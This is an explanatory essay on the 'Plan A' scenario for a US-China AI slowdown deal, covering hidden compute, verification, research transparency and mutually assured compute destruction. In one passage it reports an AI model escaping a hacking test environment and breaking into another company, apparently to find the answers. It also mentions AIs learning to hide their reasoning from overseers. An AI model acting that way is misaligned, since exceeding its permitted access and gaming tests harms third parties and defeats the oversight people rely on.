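Larsen says the group's best guess is that an intelligence explosion goes about six times slower with ten times less compute for research (80% interval 3.5 to 8). If the same rule holds for gaps larger than ten, a project with one twenty-fourth of the compute goes about twelve times slower. Kokotajlo's illustration puts the leading laboratory one year from superintelligence when the deal begins, which fits a scenario where superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. In that case, the smaller project would need about twelve years.

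The table shows the same calculation for other sizes. The last column assumes the laboratory uses only half its compute for research, as Kokotajlo estimates companies do today, while the covert project uses all of its compute for research because it has no customers.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of the world's 200 million | Years needed, against the laboratory's full 36 million | Years needed, against the 18 million it uses for research |
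|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 57 | 33 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 12 | 7 |
| 3 million | 1.5% | 7 | 4 |

So the group's result, which Alexander reports as "somewhere north of a decade", is about right for a project of median size compared with the laboratory's whole stock. It looks optimistic for 3 million chips, or if only research compute counts. The group's own model is more detailed, and the simple rule leaves out real delays. A normal laboratory keeps buying chips during its final year, whereas a covert project is limited to roughly what it hid at the start. It must also recruit good researchers and keep them quiet for a decade. Still, the scenario keeps the world below superintelligence for eleven years after the deal, and these numbers leave little margin for that.

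### What would shorten the decade

Doubling the number of hidden chips shortens the twelve-year case to seven years. If compute matters less than Larsen thinks, so that having a tenth as much slows research only by a factor of 3.5, the time is a little under six years.

Better algorithms make a bigger difference. If the project obtained a method ten times more efficient, the time it needs would fall from twelve years to two. To get the same effect from hardware, China would have to hide 15 million chips, 7.5% of the world's supply, and inspectors would have a good chance of noticing. An algorithm fits on a memory stick, and under Plan A the project could probably learn it just by reading about it.

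The AI Futures Project acknowledges this danger in an episode where a company finds a promising route to continual learning, meaning AIs that keep learning on the job. For any covert projects, it writes, "it would be a huge gift". A reader of Larsen's post cited a common estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of about one petaFLOP per second (a million billion calculations), which is about what an H100 can do. If somebody discovered how to make AIs learn as efficiently as a brain does, the reader argued, 1.5 million hidden chips could run well over a million human-level minds, some of them thinking much faster than people do.

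Another reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post, considers such a discovery likely and would therefore forbid researchers from spreading any new methods. Someone else answered that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on scale, so most new methods help only those who have a great many chips. Whether that figure is right is one of the main questions the whole plan depends on. If it is, the public projects get most of the benefit from what they publish, but if it's badly wrong, counting chips won't be enough, however thoroughly it's done. Larsen suggests studying how to encourage methods that work well at large scale and badly at small scale. Such methods would be ideal for Plan A, but nobody knows whether developers can steer research that precisely.

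A covert project could also steal a finished AI, which would save it years of research by letting it start from what the public projects had achieved. In the scenario, the participating countries quickly become confident that they can prevent such theft, so training can resume in January 2030. Larsen says that the date isn't essential, since the countries could stay paused for longer, but that the plan relies to some extent on their eventually agreeing whether theft is possible.

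The remaining assumption is the date of the deal. If the leading laboratory is three months from superintelligence at that point, instead of a year, the covert project needs three years instead of twelve. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as the group now expects, hidden copies of it could do the covert project's research from the day the deal begins.

Kokotajlo has a reply to people who think a small covert project could succeed quickly. If a secret group could reach superintelligence in two years with a tiny share of the world's chips, the big companies could presumably do it in a few months with all of theirs, so anyone who fears the covert project should fear the present race even more. That is a good argument for preferring Plan A to no deal, but it doesn't make the deal safer. If progress is fast, both the race and the covert project are dangerous, and governments would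 need to shorten the slowdown or search much harder.

The 1.5 million figure for what China could divert does not account for the chance that someone discovers the project later. Over ten years, somebody might defect, or a satellite might photograph unusual construction. Searches could also be more thorough. Larsen wants faster work on reliable lie detectors and on AI auditors that could read confidential records and report only whether they contain evidence of cheating. With a lie detector, a government could ask the other side's officials whether they know of a secret project. It could also ask its own citizens whether they are loyal, so Larsen wants the technology developed in the open to prevent any single government or company from controlling it. Members of the group had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario, and they remain very uncertain.

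### What verification research has shown so far

The AI Futures Project didn't invent most of these methods. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025), an Oxford report, describes workable ways to verify international agreements on AI, and finds that research and policy in the next few years could make them cheaper and ease the security concerns. According to the report, the prospects are worse for agreements on AI in mobile devices such as weapons, which face severe political obstacles. Plan A mostly avoids that problem because it regulates stationary data centres.

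The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) sorts verification methods into four kinds: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, checks built into hardware, and protection for whistleblowers. Plan A uses all of them. Whistleblowers probably matter more for covert projects than for declared data centres, because an unknown site has employees but no auditors or monitoring devices.

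Governments could already count chips, send inspectors, watch construction by satellite and confirm that a data centre is switched off. The tools for checking a data centre while it runs aren't ready. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes, like Kokotajlo, that a halt to training today would probably mean shutting data centres down.

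In May 2026 more than 100 researchers met at a workshop on verifying AI development. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the subjects included rerunning computations, analog sensors, confidential computing (chips that keep data encrypted while they work on it) and zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation took place as declared without revealing anything else about it. The proofs would be better than a sealed computer because neither side would have to trust the machine. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report that, according to recent analyses, such proofs are promising but impractical for the largest AIs. They also write that no technical method for verifying training exists yet, so rules based on the amount of training compute rely on what companies report about themselves.

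The AI Futures Project recommends first building inference-only verification, which confirms that a site isn't training anything, and then verified training, which checks that training stays within agreed limits. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the field's effort into the first. Verified training is probably harder, but it is what would allow some training to continue. In Plan A's scenario, training resumes about half a year after it stops. If verified training weren't ready by then, governments would have to either extend the halt, while pressure from the companies grew every month, or resume training with weaker checks.

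Plan A makes verification easier by requiring developers to publish what happens in their training centres. Inspectors there can look at everything directly, so they don't need to check secrets without seeing them. Only sites that serve customers need the hardest cryptography. Companies would more readily accept a deal that let them keep their training methods secret, but it would be much harder to verify.

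The deal would expose these tools to a national intelligence service with physical access to the machines and years to work on them. None of the tools has yet faced such an attacker, and a device that performs well in a friendly laboratory may fail badly against one. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* proposes a funded team of attackers who would control the tests and publish every result, including failures. That seems a better use of the next year or two than more designs on paper. Chinese and American officials would also have more reason to trust equipment that their own experts had tried to break.

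### When officials explain the evidence away

Even perfect equipment only produces evidence, so someone still has to decide whether a gap in the records is a clerical error or the first sign of a covert project, and then act. Plan A gives governments strong reasons not to cheat, because the other side could respond by destroying their new data centres. It does much less to stop an honest official from interpreting an ambiguous report in whatever way is convenient.

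The estimate of how many chips China could hide counts what it could divert without giving the United States *unambiguous* evidence. A secret project might well leave plenty of ambiguous evidence, such as missing shipments, odd power use at a dam or a rumour from a former employee. In the scenario, the deal has the American economy growing extraordinarily fast by the early 2030s. A president who accused China of cheating would be risking that growth on ambiguous evidence, and some advisers would say the missing shipments were probably just lost.

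Officials can also suspect a covert project that doesn't exist, and a false accusation could wreck the deal as thoroughly as a real project could. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly because of weapons programmes that inspectors had failed to find and that turned out not to exist.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the group's "number one concern" is that regulators will approve something very dangerous, and that anyone who is really afraid of this should prefer a shutdown. He would give regulators more time and information, and let outsiders see that information too. If a company tries to persuade a regulator that its new training method is safe, its competitors can study the same records and have a strong incentive to argue that it isn't.

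This answer works well for declared data centres, where everyone can see the logs, but less well for covert projects. Evidence of those would come from spies, satellites and intercepted messages, which governments keep secret to protect their sources, so competitors and academics couldn't check it. The two countries could limit wishful thinking by agreeing in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear. For example, a discrepancy of more than 50,000 chips could automatically give the other side the right to inspect, within a week, any site it named. Officials could then demand an inspection without first accusing anyone of cheating, though they would still have to decide what to do if the host refused.

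## Publishing research and raising the limit on AI capability, 2030 to 2035

In January 2030, after a halt of about six months, the scenario's AI companies start training again. They are the same companies as before the deal, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and they still own their data centres and sell their products. But they now train only at monitored sites, and no new AI may exceed the capability limit. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United States and China raise this limit at the same rate until 2035.

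### Who raises the limit, and on what evidence

Each country regulates its own companies, watches how other countries regulate theirs, and objects when it sees something it dislikes, with no world authority setting the limit. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the most frustrating misconception about Plan A is that it creates a global regulator. But the two governments need a shared timetable, which *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, calls a "capabilities schedule". To draw it up, they have to decide which abilities are still too dangerous and when an advance is worth some risk. The AIs that companies release to the public should be bad at AI research in particular, presumably so that customers can't use them to start an intelligence explosion.

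A company that wants to go up a step has to present a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the new AI is safe enough to train or use. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli, Larsen and others, describes four arguments that a developer can make. The developer can argue that the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards are strong enough to stop it from causing one, or that it is trustworthy even though it could do great harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer can rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible.

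As the limit rises, developers have to change how they argue that an AI is safe. It is already hard to show that an AI is unable to do serious harm. In 2026 an OpenAI model taking a hacking test escaped the test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers. By 2035 the best AIs match the best human hackers and biologists, so developers have to show instead that they can control the AIs. To go beyond that level, they have to show that an AI deserves trust.

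A step can come late for several reasons. The countries might doubt that they can protect their AIs from theft. A safety case might fail, or a new training method might make an old safety case irrelevant. Kokotajlo expects that developers will have to stop and reassess several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. One government may also accept a safety case that the other rejects.

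### More computing power, fewer new methods

The countries try to get most of the improvement in AI from more compute, since better methods are harder to contain. Among new methods, they prefer those that a covert project would struggle to copy, such as a huge library of practice tasks or software tuned to one design of chip. A new architecture (the basic design of an AI's network) would be easy to copy because a short paper can describe it.

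Governments ban some methods but don't make them secret. Anyone can still read about a banned method, but no company may use it at a licensed site, where monitors would detect it. A covert project could ignore the ban, so according to *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, the main safeguard is to keep researchers from developing dangerous methods.

Regulators could limit the large experiments that researchers use to test new ideas, but Larsen doesn't know how much this would slow the discovery of better methods. If the effect would be small, governments would need to try something else, such as limiting the total supply of chips. Some decisions would be hard even for well-informed regulators. The supplement gives the example of a new architecture that is more dangerous because it learns from less data, but safer because people can interpret it more easily.

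### What the public can see

The rule of total research transparency applies to training sites. Each site is a campus where several companies have data centres, and American and Chinese monitors make sure that every company logs its activity. Part of the log is sealed, and nobody may look at it, including the company's own researchers. This part contains the AIs' weights, their internal activity, and some training data and settings. The rest includes code, prompts and the AIs' written reasoning, and anyone in the world can request material from it. For example, a member of the public could have an AI search it and write a short report on one area of research.

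Anyone can buy computing time at a training site and get the same access as the company's researchers. A university in Brazil could run experiments on a partly trained AI or check how quickly it was improving.

To stop people from smuggling out an AI's weights, a training site may send out only about one megabyte of data per second. People bid for a share of this connection, and the site posts a free copy online of everything they take out. Alexander writes that stealing an AI this way would take decades, but that depends on how much of the connection the thief can use. One megabyte per second is about 31 terabytes a year. If an AI had ten trillion weights, stored at one byte each, a thief could take them in four months using the whole connection, but would need more than 30 years if they had to hide the weights in 1% of the traffic.

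Customers' use of AI stays private, with large exceptions. Companies must keep records when customers use AI for dangerous work, such as building robots or doing research relevant to engineered pandemics. Guards carry all of those records, along with some from ordinary customers, to the training sites, where safety researchers can study them. Companies may serve ordinary customers without keeping any record, but only with AIs behind the frontier.

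*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, argues that these guarantees are very weak. By its account, companies worldwide may use 100,000 H100-equivalents to serve customers with no record at all, another 100 million with a partial, probabilistic guarantee of privacy, and 100 billion with no guarantee. The fully private share would be about a millionth of the total. The critic fears that governments could see nearly everything people do with AI, and that nothing in the deal would stop them from dropping the privacy rules. One of the scenario's authors replied that surveillance would be even worse under Plans B, C and D, and that Plan A would still work with a much larger private share. If a larger share would work, governments should adopt it, because it would remove one of the best reasons for citizens to oppose the deal.

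### Why publish so much

The main reason to publish research is to help governments make better decisions. At present, the people who know most about a new AI work for the company that made it, so a regulator has to consult experts who want a particular answer. Rival companies would be more critical of each other's AIs, but they share an interest in light regulation of the whole industry. If the evidence is public, anyone can point out a flaw in a safety case, and judges can check whether a regulator is treating companies fairly.

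Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that evaluates AIs, described the alternative to publishing research in *Total research transparency would be nice*, published in Planned Obsolescence in July 2026. METR had just spent several months studying the risk that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta might lose control of their AIs. It had to show in advance how each question related to that risk, so it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they liked. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss everything the companies had shared. When more people could, they raised a series of new points. A friend of Cotra's compared the process to inspecting a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of "any doors that might be unlocked".

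Cotra's account is good evidence that audits work badly when companies decide what the auditors may see. It is weaker evidence for publishing everything, because an auditor with a legal right to see all the records, and to discuss them with a few dozen outside experts, would avoid most of these problems. Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought more normal auditing would probably be enough, but Kokotajlo didn't trust the auditors and insisted on full publication.

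Cotra also argues that publication makes vague rules enforceable. Many AI companies say they don't intend to put too much "training pressure" on their AIs' written reasoning, since that could teach an AI to hide what it is thinking. Outsiders can't check this today, and several companies have admitted breaking the rule by accident. With public logs, researchers at rival companies could see a violation as it happened and complain, even if no one had defined "too much" in advance.

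Publication also changes what companies try to invent. Many researchers want AIs to keep reasoning in readable text so that people can check it for signs of trouble. An AI that reasoned in streams of numbers, known as "neuralese", might be more capable, so each company has a reason to develop one before its rivals do. That reason largely disappears if the company has to share the method immediately.

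This effect may be smaller than the authors hope. The first company to use a method could still profit from it for some months while others caught up. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post, *AI 2040 Plan A*, also pointed out that researchers made most of the great advances in AI without keeping them secret. Google, for example, published the transformer, the architecture OpenAI and Anthropic built their success on.

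In the AI Futures Project's scenario, published methods and the slowly rising limit let dozens of companies reach the frontier, though they still have to buy chips and assemble their own substitute for any training data the leaders keep private. Customers who distrust one country's AIs can use another's, and no president or chief executive controls the only good ones. A company would struggle to secretly train its AIs to promote its owner's politics, because anyone could find the evidence in the training records.

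### What publishing costs

The leading companies would lose the most from publishing their research, because their methods are their main advantage over competitors. Cotra writes that total research transparency would essentially wipe out their "ludicrously valuable" intellectual property. It would also erase much of America's lead over China. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* expects opposition from these companies and from much of the American executive branch, and Kokotajlo thinks research transparency is probably the least likely part of Plan A to happen. Larsen would like someone to study whether a weaker rule could keep many of the benefits and be much easier to pass.

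The requirement to publish can also harm safety research. A company that tests its AI for bad behaviour would have to publish embarrassing results, so it might choose tests it expects the AI to pass.

Publication also helps covert projects by spreading dangerous methods. The supplement compares three publication rules and gives rough guesses of how much of the progress in methods would leak under each.

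| Rule | What leaves the training site | Share of progress that leaks | Can outsiders judge safety cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except weights and some of the data | 67% | Yes |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments approve, weights on their way to customer sites, and the researchers themselves | 47% | Partly, depending on what the reports leave out |
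| Algorithmic security | Only weights on their way to customer sites; researchers and auditors stay inside and can't communicate with anyone outside | 14% | No |

The group says that its members aren't security experts, so these figures deserve little weight individually, but comparing them is still useful. Filtered transparency leaks about 70% as much as full publication, because researchers remember what they have seen when they go home. Preventing most leaks would mean confining the researchers and auditors, and everyone else would have to trust them. The figures don't account for delays, though, and a covert project that learned of a method two years late would lose much of the benefit.

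Plan A recommends full publication because its authors worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects. Covert projects could easily become the greater worry if somebody published a method that made a small number of chips enough for superintelligence. The reader who mentioned Google, and who wants to forbid the spread of new methods, would keep Chinese officials constantly present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another reader objected that if the officials learned of an extremely efficient method, both governments would have it, and each could use it without the other knowing. Secrecy would keep the method from terrorists and small states, but not from the two governments most able to run a large covert project. One of Plan A's authors was open to such restrictions if there were enough political support, but warned that they would make it harder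 for the public to judge safety cases.

### Why the limit doesn't rise more slowly

Alexander's objection to a shutdown also applies to keeping the limit at its 2030 level for a few decades instead of raising it every year, because the deal probably wouldn't last that long. Russia suspended its participation in New START, which capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, three years before the treaty lapsed, and the United States left the Iran agreement in 2018 under a new president. Inspectors hadn't uncovered a secret weapons programme in either case. Plan A's deal could collapse in the same way even if its inspections worked perfectly, since it has to survive the American elections of 2032 and 2036.

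Two examples are too few to show how long such a deal would last. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, has been in force since 1970. Larsen wants more serious research on how often agreements break down, and points out that Plan A would be a much bigger agreement than its predecessors.

Covert projects might need little more than a decade to succeed, which is another reason to keep raising the limit. But Kokotajlo warns against raising it too fast, because a covert project would probably copy much of its progress from public projects and so speed up with them.

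Training a dangerous AI also takes fewer chips over time. Suppose it takes a million in 2030. If better chips and methods halve that number every year, it will take about a thousand in 2040. If they cut it by two-thirds every year, it will take 17. Inspectors might find a thousand chips, but they have little hope of finding 17. At that point, no agreement could work without trust. Alexander says that governments have some easy ways to slow this trend, but that stopping it could require authoritarian measures or slower economic growth.

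Alexander adds that AI could help prevent other disasters, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so at some point waiting would become more dangerous than AI. He thinks this argument allows for decades of delay.

These are good reasons not to wait fifty years, but they don't show that five years is the right time to reach top-expert level. Alexander himself speaks of using the deal "within a decade or two". Only the estimate for covert projects suggests a period close to ten years. If inspectors became much better at finding hidden chips, governments could safely raise the limit more slowly.

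### When the two governments disagree

In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising early results in continual learning in 2031. It thinks it could build an AI that learns on the job from fairly little data. Because the research is public, companies and nonprofits around the world soon notice.

The method could be worth an enormous amount of money. But safety cases depend on testing an AI before its release, and an AI that kept learning could pick up dangerous abilities afterwards. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, while American regulators and independent assessors want to ban it. The dispute reaches the US president, who calls Xi Jinping. The two leaders bargain, threaten and yell at each other. Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too, and the regulators work out the details.

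Transparency works well in this story because the Americans find out about the method early enough to object. But the deal doesn't settle what happens if Xi refuses. The American president could give in, and would then face pressure to let American companies use the method too. He could threaten China over trade or Taiwan. Or he could start destroying the data centres that China has built under the deal, and expect China to do the same to America's.

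*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A is only half a deal, because it has plenty of detail on how the two countries would watch each other and how each could destroy the other's compute, but almost none on how they would decide what to allow. In the scenario, a training practice ends up banned everywhere if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. The critic asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", and argues that countries sign agreements so that raw power doesn't settle every dispute, as with the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes.

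The World Trade Organization is a mixed example. The United States blocked appointments to its appeals body, which stopped hearing cases in 2019. But governments had mostly obeyed its rulings for more than twenty years, longer than Plan A needs.

The critic also complains that bargaining power has nothing to do with wisdom. The scenario's governments ban the right methods and pause at the right time, but how they make decisions gives no particular reason to expect this. Plan A distrusts competition between AI companies because it rewards recklessness, but doesn't work out what competition between governments inside the deal would reward. Larsen expects industry to put tens of trillions of dollars' worth of pressure on governments to avoid regulation, so a regulator might well approve a risky method because it was profitable.

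The critic doubts the gap would be easy to fill. A procedure that suits the United States would tend not to suit China, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

One of the authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to propose and still thought it had made the best choice, but would gladly adopt a better institution if someone designed one. In the meantime, the author argued, a deal in which countries can see each other's research and "muddle through" case by case would be a significant improvement on the present. The critic answered that the lack of structure would discourage governments from signing, because a leader in Beijing or Washington would be accepting a definite danger, that a rival could cripple the economy at will, to reduce a vague one.

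The author is probably right that a vague deal would be better than none, but that doesn't answer the critic's point about whether anyone would sign it. A default rule would help, such as keeping a new method barred until both governments approve it. In the 2031 dispute, the Chinese company would have to wait while Beijing tried to convince Washington. The rule treats both countries alike, so it is less one-sided than the critic expects any procedure to be. But each government could abuse it by blocking whatever the other country's companies discovered, and the country that discovered more would suffer more.

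Kokotajlo hopes the bargaining will eventually become a more formal process in which technical experts make most of the decisions. He also thinks regulators are most likely to approve something dangerous early in the deal, when they have little experience. That would mean they make their riskiest decisions in the early 2030s, when the process is least formal.

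## What happens to the computers if the deal breaks down

Under Plan A, governments hold back AI's capabilities for a decade while companies build more computers than ever. If the deal then collapsed, the companies could use all those computers for AI research, and the new race would go much faster than the one the deal had stopped. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson, who commented on a draft of the scenario, calls the accumulated compute "dry tinder". He compares the situation to a city that stops a fire outside its gates and then studies it from huge, highly flammable structures.

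*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's writers, says the extra compute could easily make a failed slowdown riskier than no slowdown at all. Plan A's solution is mutually assured compute destruction, which would let the United States and China destroy each other's new data centres if the deal breaks down. Much of the case for Plan A therefore depends on whether a government would really do it.

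### From a year to two weeks, and then to a day

Davidson takes the growth of compute from one of the scenario's supplements. The world's stock grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (fivefold) a year from 2030 to 2033, and by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040. At these rates, the world has roughly 100 times as much compute by the start of 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040, using the midpoint of 0.2 for the later years.

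The other input is how much more compute speeds up an intelligence explosion. If each tenfold increase in compute makes the explosion *m* times faster, then after *n* tenfold increases, an explosion that would have taken a year takes 365 ÷ *m*ⁿ days. Davidson sets *m* at 5 and attributes that figure to the AI Futures Project. With that figure, an explosion in 2033 would be 25 times faster and take about two weeks, while one in 2040 would be about 600 times faster and take 14 hours.

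The table also shows Larsen's best guess, the two ends of the range around it, and a much lower value.

| Speed-up from ten times more compute | A one-year explosion, if the deal fails in 2033 | If it fails in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 23 days |
| 3.5 (low end of Larsen's range) | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 (Davidson) | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 (Larsen's best guess) | 10 days | 7 hours |
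| 8 (high end of Larsen's range) | 6 days | 2 hours |

So both inputs come from the plan's authors, and Davidson only combined them. As an illustration, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that companies one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be about one month from it in 2033. The low end of Larsen's range gives the same figure.

The result for 2033 also holds without an extraordinary boom in chipmaking. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Three more years at that rate would multiply it by 36, and with Davidson's multiplier the year would still shrink to a month.

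The result for 2040 is much less certain. Ten thousand times the scenario's 2029 stock would be about 2 trillion H100-equivalents. Running that many actual H100s would take roughly 400 times as much electricity as the world now generates, so reaching that total would require both far more efficient chips and an enormous expansion of the power supply. The multiplier is also uncertain at this scale. It comes from a model in *How much slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute*, in which the rate of software improvement equals research effort divided by a difficulty term that rises as the software gets better. Compute for experiments accounts for almost all of the research effort. The model was built to study a single tenfold cut in compute, but Davidson applies its result four times over in the opposite direction, to cover a 10,000-fold increase.

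A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some research steps take time however much compute is available. If a researcher has to wait a week to see how an experiment went, a thousand times more chips won't make the result come sooner. If 5% of the original year, about 18 days, is waiting that nobody can shorten, Davidson's two weeks in 2033 become 32 days, and the 14 hours in 2040 become 19 days. Governments could do something about a breach in 19 days, but probably not in 14 hours.

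However, the calculation leaves out any progress made during the deal. By 2035 the scenario's AIs match top human experts, so a race that began then would have less progress left to make. A country that left the deal could also start using all the published methods that governments had banned at once. Davidson adds that every year more companies and countries acquire enough compute for a dangerous race, so there are more of them to watch.

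How bad this is depends on what would have happened without a deal. Davidson points out that if an ordinary intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster can't make things much worse. But suppose that without a deal, a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10%. Plan A could then create the danger it was meant to prevent, because it removes the shortage. Someone who is only moderately worried about AI should therefore take the accumulated compute more seriously than someone who expects disaster.

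### How the deal might end

*AI 2040: Plan A* estimates a roughly 48% chance that a deal like this would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. The figure comes from a supplement on the deal's decline, and *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by a co-author of the plan, rounds it to 50%.

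If the risk of the deal failing were the same every year, 48% over ten years would mean a little over 6% a year. A deal that began in 2029 would have a 23% chance of failing by 2033 and a 28% chance of failing between 2033 and 2040. More than half of the risk would fall in the years when, on Davidson's figures, a resumed race takes two weeks or less.

Kokotajlo gives several examples of how a breakdown could begin. A country might start an intelligence explosion and ignore everyone's threats, or stop publishing what its data centres do, leaving others to guess. The two powers might go to war over something unrelated, such as Taiwan. Or a new American president who is very keen on AI might take office after some real progress on alignment, and companies might announce that they now see a safe way to superintelligence.

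The estimate also covers deals that weaken without collapsing, which may be the harder case. Regulators might defer more to companies each year and approve slightly riskier training runs while inspections continued as normal. Destroying data centres is a response to a clear breach, but there might never be one, and each step would seem too small to justify wrecking two economies.

The same co-author puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or is on track to, at about 20%. They think a decline of the deal would turn out slightly better than a successful covert project, by a factor of about 1.3, but is the bigger danger because it is more likely. This is a useful correction to the public discussion of Plan A, which has concentrated on hidden chips, because even a perfect search for them would not stop a president from openly withdrawing.

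### Data centres in Mongolia and Canada

Before Plan A, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed keeping the peace through the threat of sabotage. Under their scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states would sabotage the AI projects of any rival that tried to dominate through AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes Plan A's arrangement as a version of this. The main difference is that Plan A makes each side's vulnerability part of the agreement. According to the AI Futures Project, the world "intentionally enters a regime of mutually assured compute destruction", and each country designs its new data centres so that the other can disable them.

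They do this in two ways. The first is a kill switch. American and Chinese chips work only while they keep receiving encrypted messages from the other country. If either country stops sending them, the other's chips stop working without anyone getting hurt.

The second proposal is for the United States to build its new data centres in Mongolia and for China to build its own in Canada, so that each country could seize the other's sites if the deal broke down. Kokotajlo expects that the people inside would destroy their chips before the soldiers arrived, to keep the other side from getting them. He wants the sites abroad because if China had to fire missiles at data centres in Northern Virginia, right outside Washington, that could easily start a world war.

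Each country's data centres would sit close to its main rival because, the co-author argues, if they were further away, the two countries might fight over them, one side might successfully defend its own, or both might decide that attacking wasn't worth the trouble. Mongolia lies between China and Russia, so the United States would have little hope of defending anything there, and every rack of chips would have to reach the site through or over one of those two countries.

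Some people told the group that the United States would never agree to put its data centres in Mongolia. Others thought kill switches would be harder to get accepted, because politicians distrust technical mechanisms that someone might find a way to cheat. Kokotajlo would use both, since nobody knows which will be less unpopular. If Canadians refuse, he would pick another country. He thinks several would volunteer, because a host could demand money, a share of the data centres, or access to what they do. The host would also gain the power to destroy the data centres. Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than sovereign states. The complaint is fair, particularly for Canada, which would be inviting American troops to seize property on its soil if a treaty between two other countries failed.

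Each country also keeps a reserve of chips in "cold storage" that the other side can't destroy. The reserves are much smaller than the new data centres, and their relative sizes reflect the balance of compute before the deal. If the deal broke down, both sides would fall back on these reserves, leaving them with roughly the compute they started with.

| | Share of compute in 2040, with the deal working | Share after the new data centres are destroyed |
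|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 80% |
| China | 20% | 8% |
| Rest of the world | 45% | 12% |

The American advantage over China would rise from less than 2:1 to 10:1. If the reserves also matched the pre-deal stock in size, the two sides would have destroyed about 99.99% of the world's compute in 2040. A race would then take about as long as in 2030, except that everyone would know the methods published in the ten years since.

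### Three ways it could fail

Davidson sees three challenges. The first is detecting a breach quickly and reliably. A country planning to leave the deal would first undermine the monitoring equipment, then start its intelligence explosion in secret and keep copying out the results. It would also prepare to defend its own data centres and attack the other side's as soon as anyone noticed. Millions of expert-level AIs could help it look for weaknesses in the equipment. Davidson suggests safeguards that stop AIs everywhere from helping with this search, but admits that people need to study the same weaknesses to fix them.

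Kokotajlo argues that because training sites publish their logs as the work happens, rival companies and foreign governments would spot anything alarming almost at once. This is a good argument when a company breaks the rules without its government noticing, but a weaker one when the government itself is cheating, because it would be faking the logs. The slow connection out of each training site helps a little, since a thief would need months to send out an AI's weights. But a government that was breaking the deal could fly the weights out on a case of hard drives, and the most important new methods would fit in a short document.

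The second challenge is to destroy the compute in time. The defecting country might have secretly disabled the kill switches, and could fly in troops to hold its data centres for a few more days. Davidson would therefore ban American forces from Mongolia and the surrounding region, with similar rules for other countries.

Placing data centres where rivals could destroy them is harder to arrange when more than two powers are involved. Suppose Europe catches up and puts some of its data centres within reach of the United States and some within reach of China. The United States could no longer stop Europe on its own, and would have to trust China to destroy its share. China and Europe could instead run an intelligence explosion together. This problem matters because countries other than the United States and China would have 45% of the world's compute by 2040. Kokotajlo expects "political squabbling"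 about who gets to destroy what, and thinks it quite plausible that the two sides would fail to agree. He would want the major powers, but not North Korea, to be able to destroy data centres.

A reader of the Forethought essay thought good enough verification would solve most of these problems. It might solve the first, and it would help with the second because a government that learned of a breach early would have more time to act. It would do little about the third, Davidson's biggest worry, because the injured country might know exactly what was happening and be able to stop it, but decide not to.

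### Why a government might not go through with it

If the United States breaks the deal and China responds by destroying the American data centres, the United States will destroy China's, and both economies will certainly suffer immense losses. If China joins the race instead, it keeps its data centres. Destroying the American ones also wouldn't help China win, because the United States would already have pulled ahead and copied its results out of them, and China's share of the remaining compute would fall from 20% to 8%.

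Destroying the data centres alone would not be enough, because a country that kept its chip factories could soon rebuild its compute, and one that kept its robots could soon rebuild the factories. Plan A therefore puts both in special economic zones within the rival's reach. Davidson concludes that carrying out the threat in full would mean destroying most of the physical economy. As an early example of the political pressure, Davidson mentions that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips. The pressure against bombing most of the economy would be many times greater.

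Kokotajlo agrees that destroying compute would be hugely costly, but says "that's good". If it were cheap, governments would threaten it over tariffs, and one country could dictate what AI research everyone else did. He wants a threat that a government would carry out only to prevent something even worse, such as a rival disempowering it completely. Governments would handle lesser disputes through ordinary diplomacy. Every year of growth also gives both sides more to lose by breaking the deal.

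A growing AI economy also gives governments more to lose by enforcing the deal. Suppose a president thinks that losing control to a rival or a rogue AI would be ten times as bad as losing the AI economy. Destroying the data centres is then worthwhile once the chance of disaster exceeds 10%. If the economy grows until the disaster is only twice as bad, the chance has to exceed 50%. The president might also have only a few days to estimate that chance, using evidence that the other side is trying to confuse.

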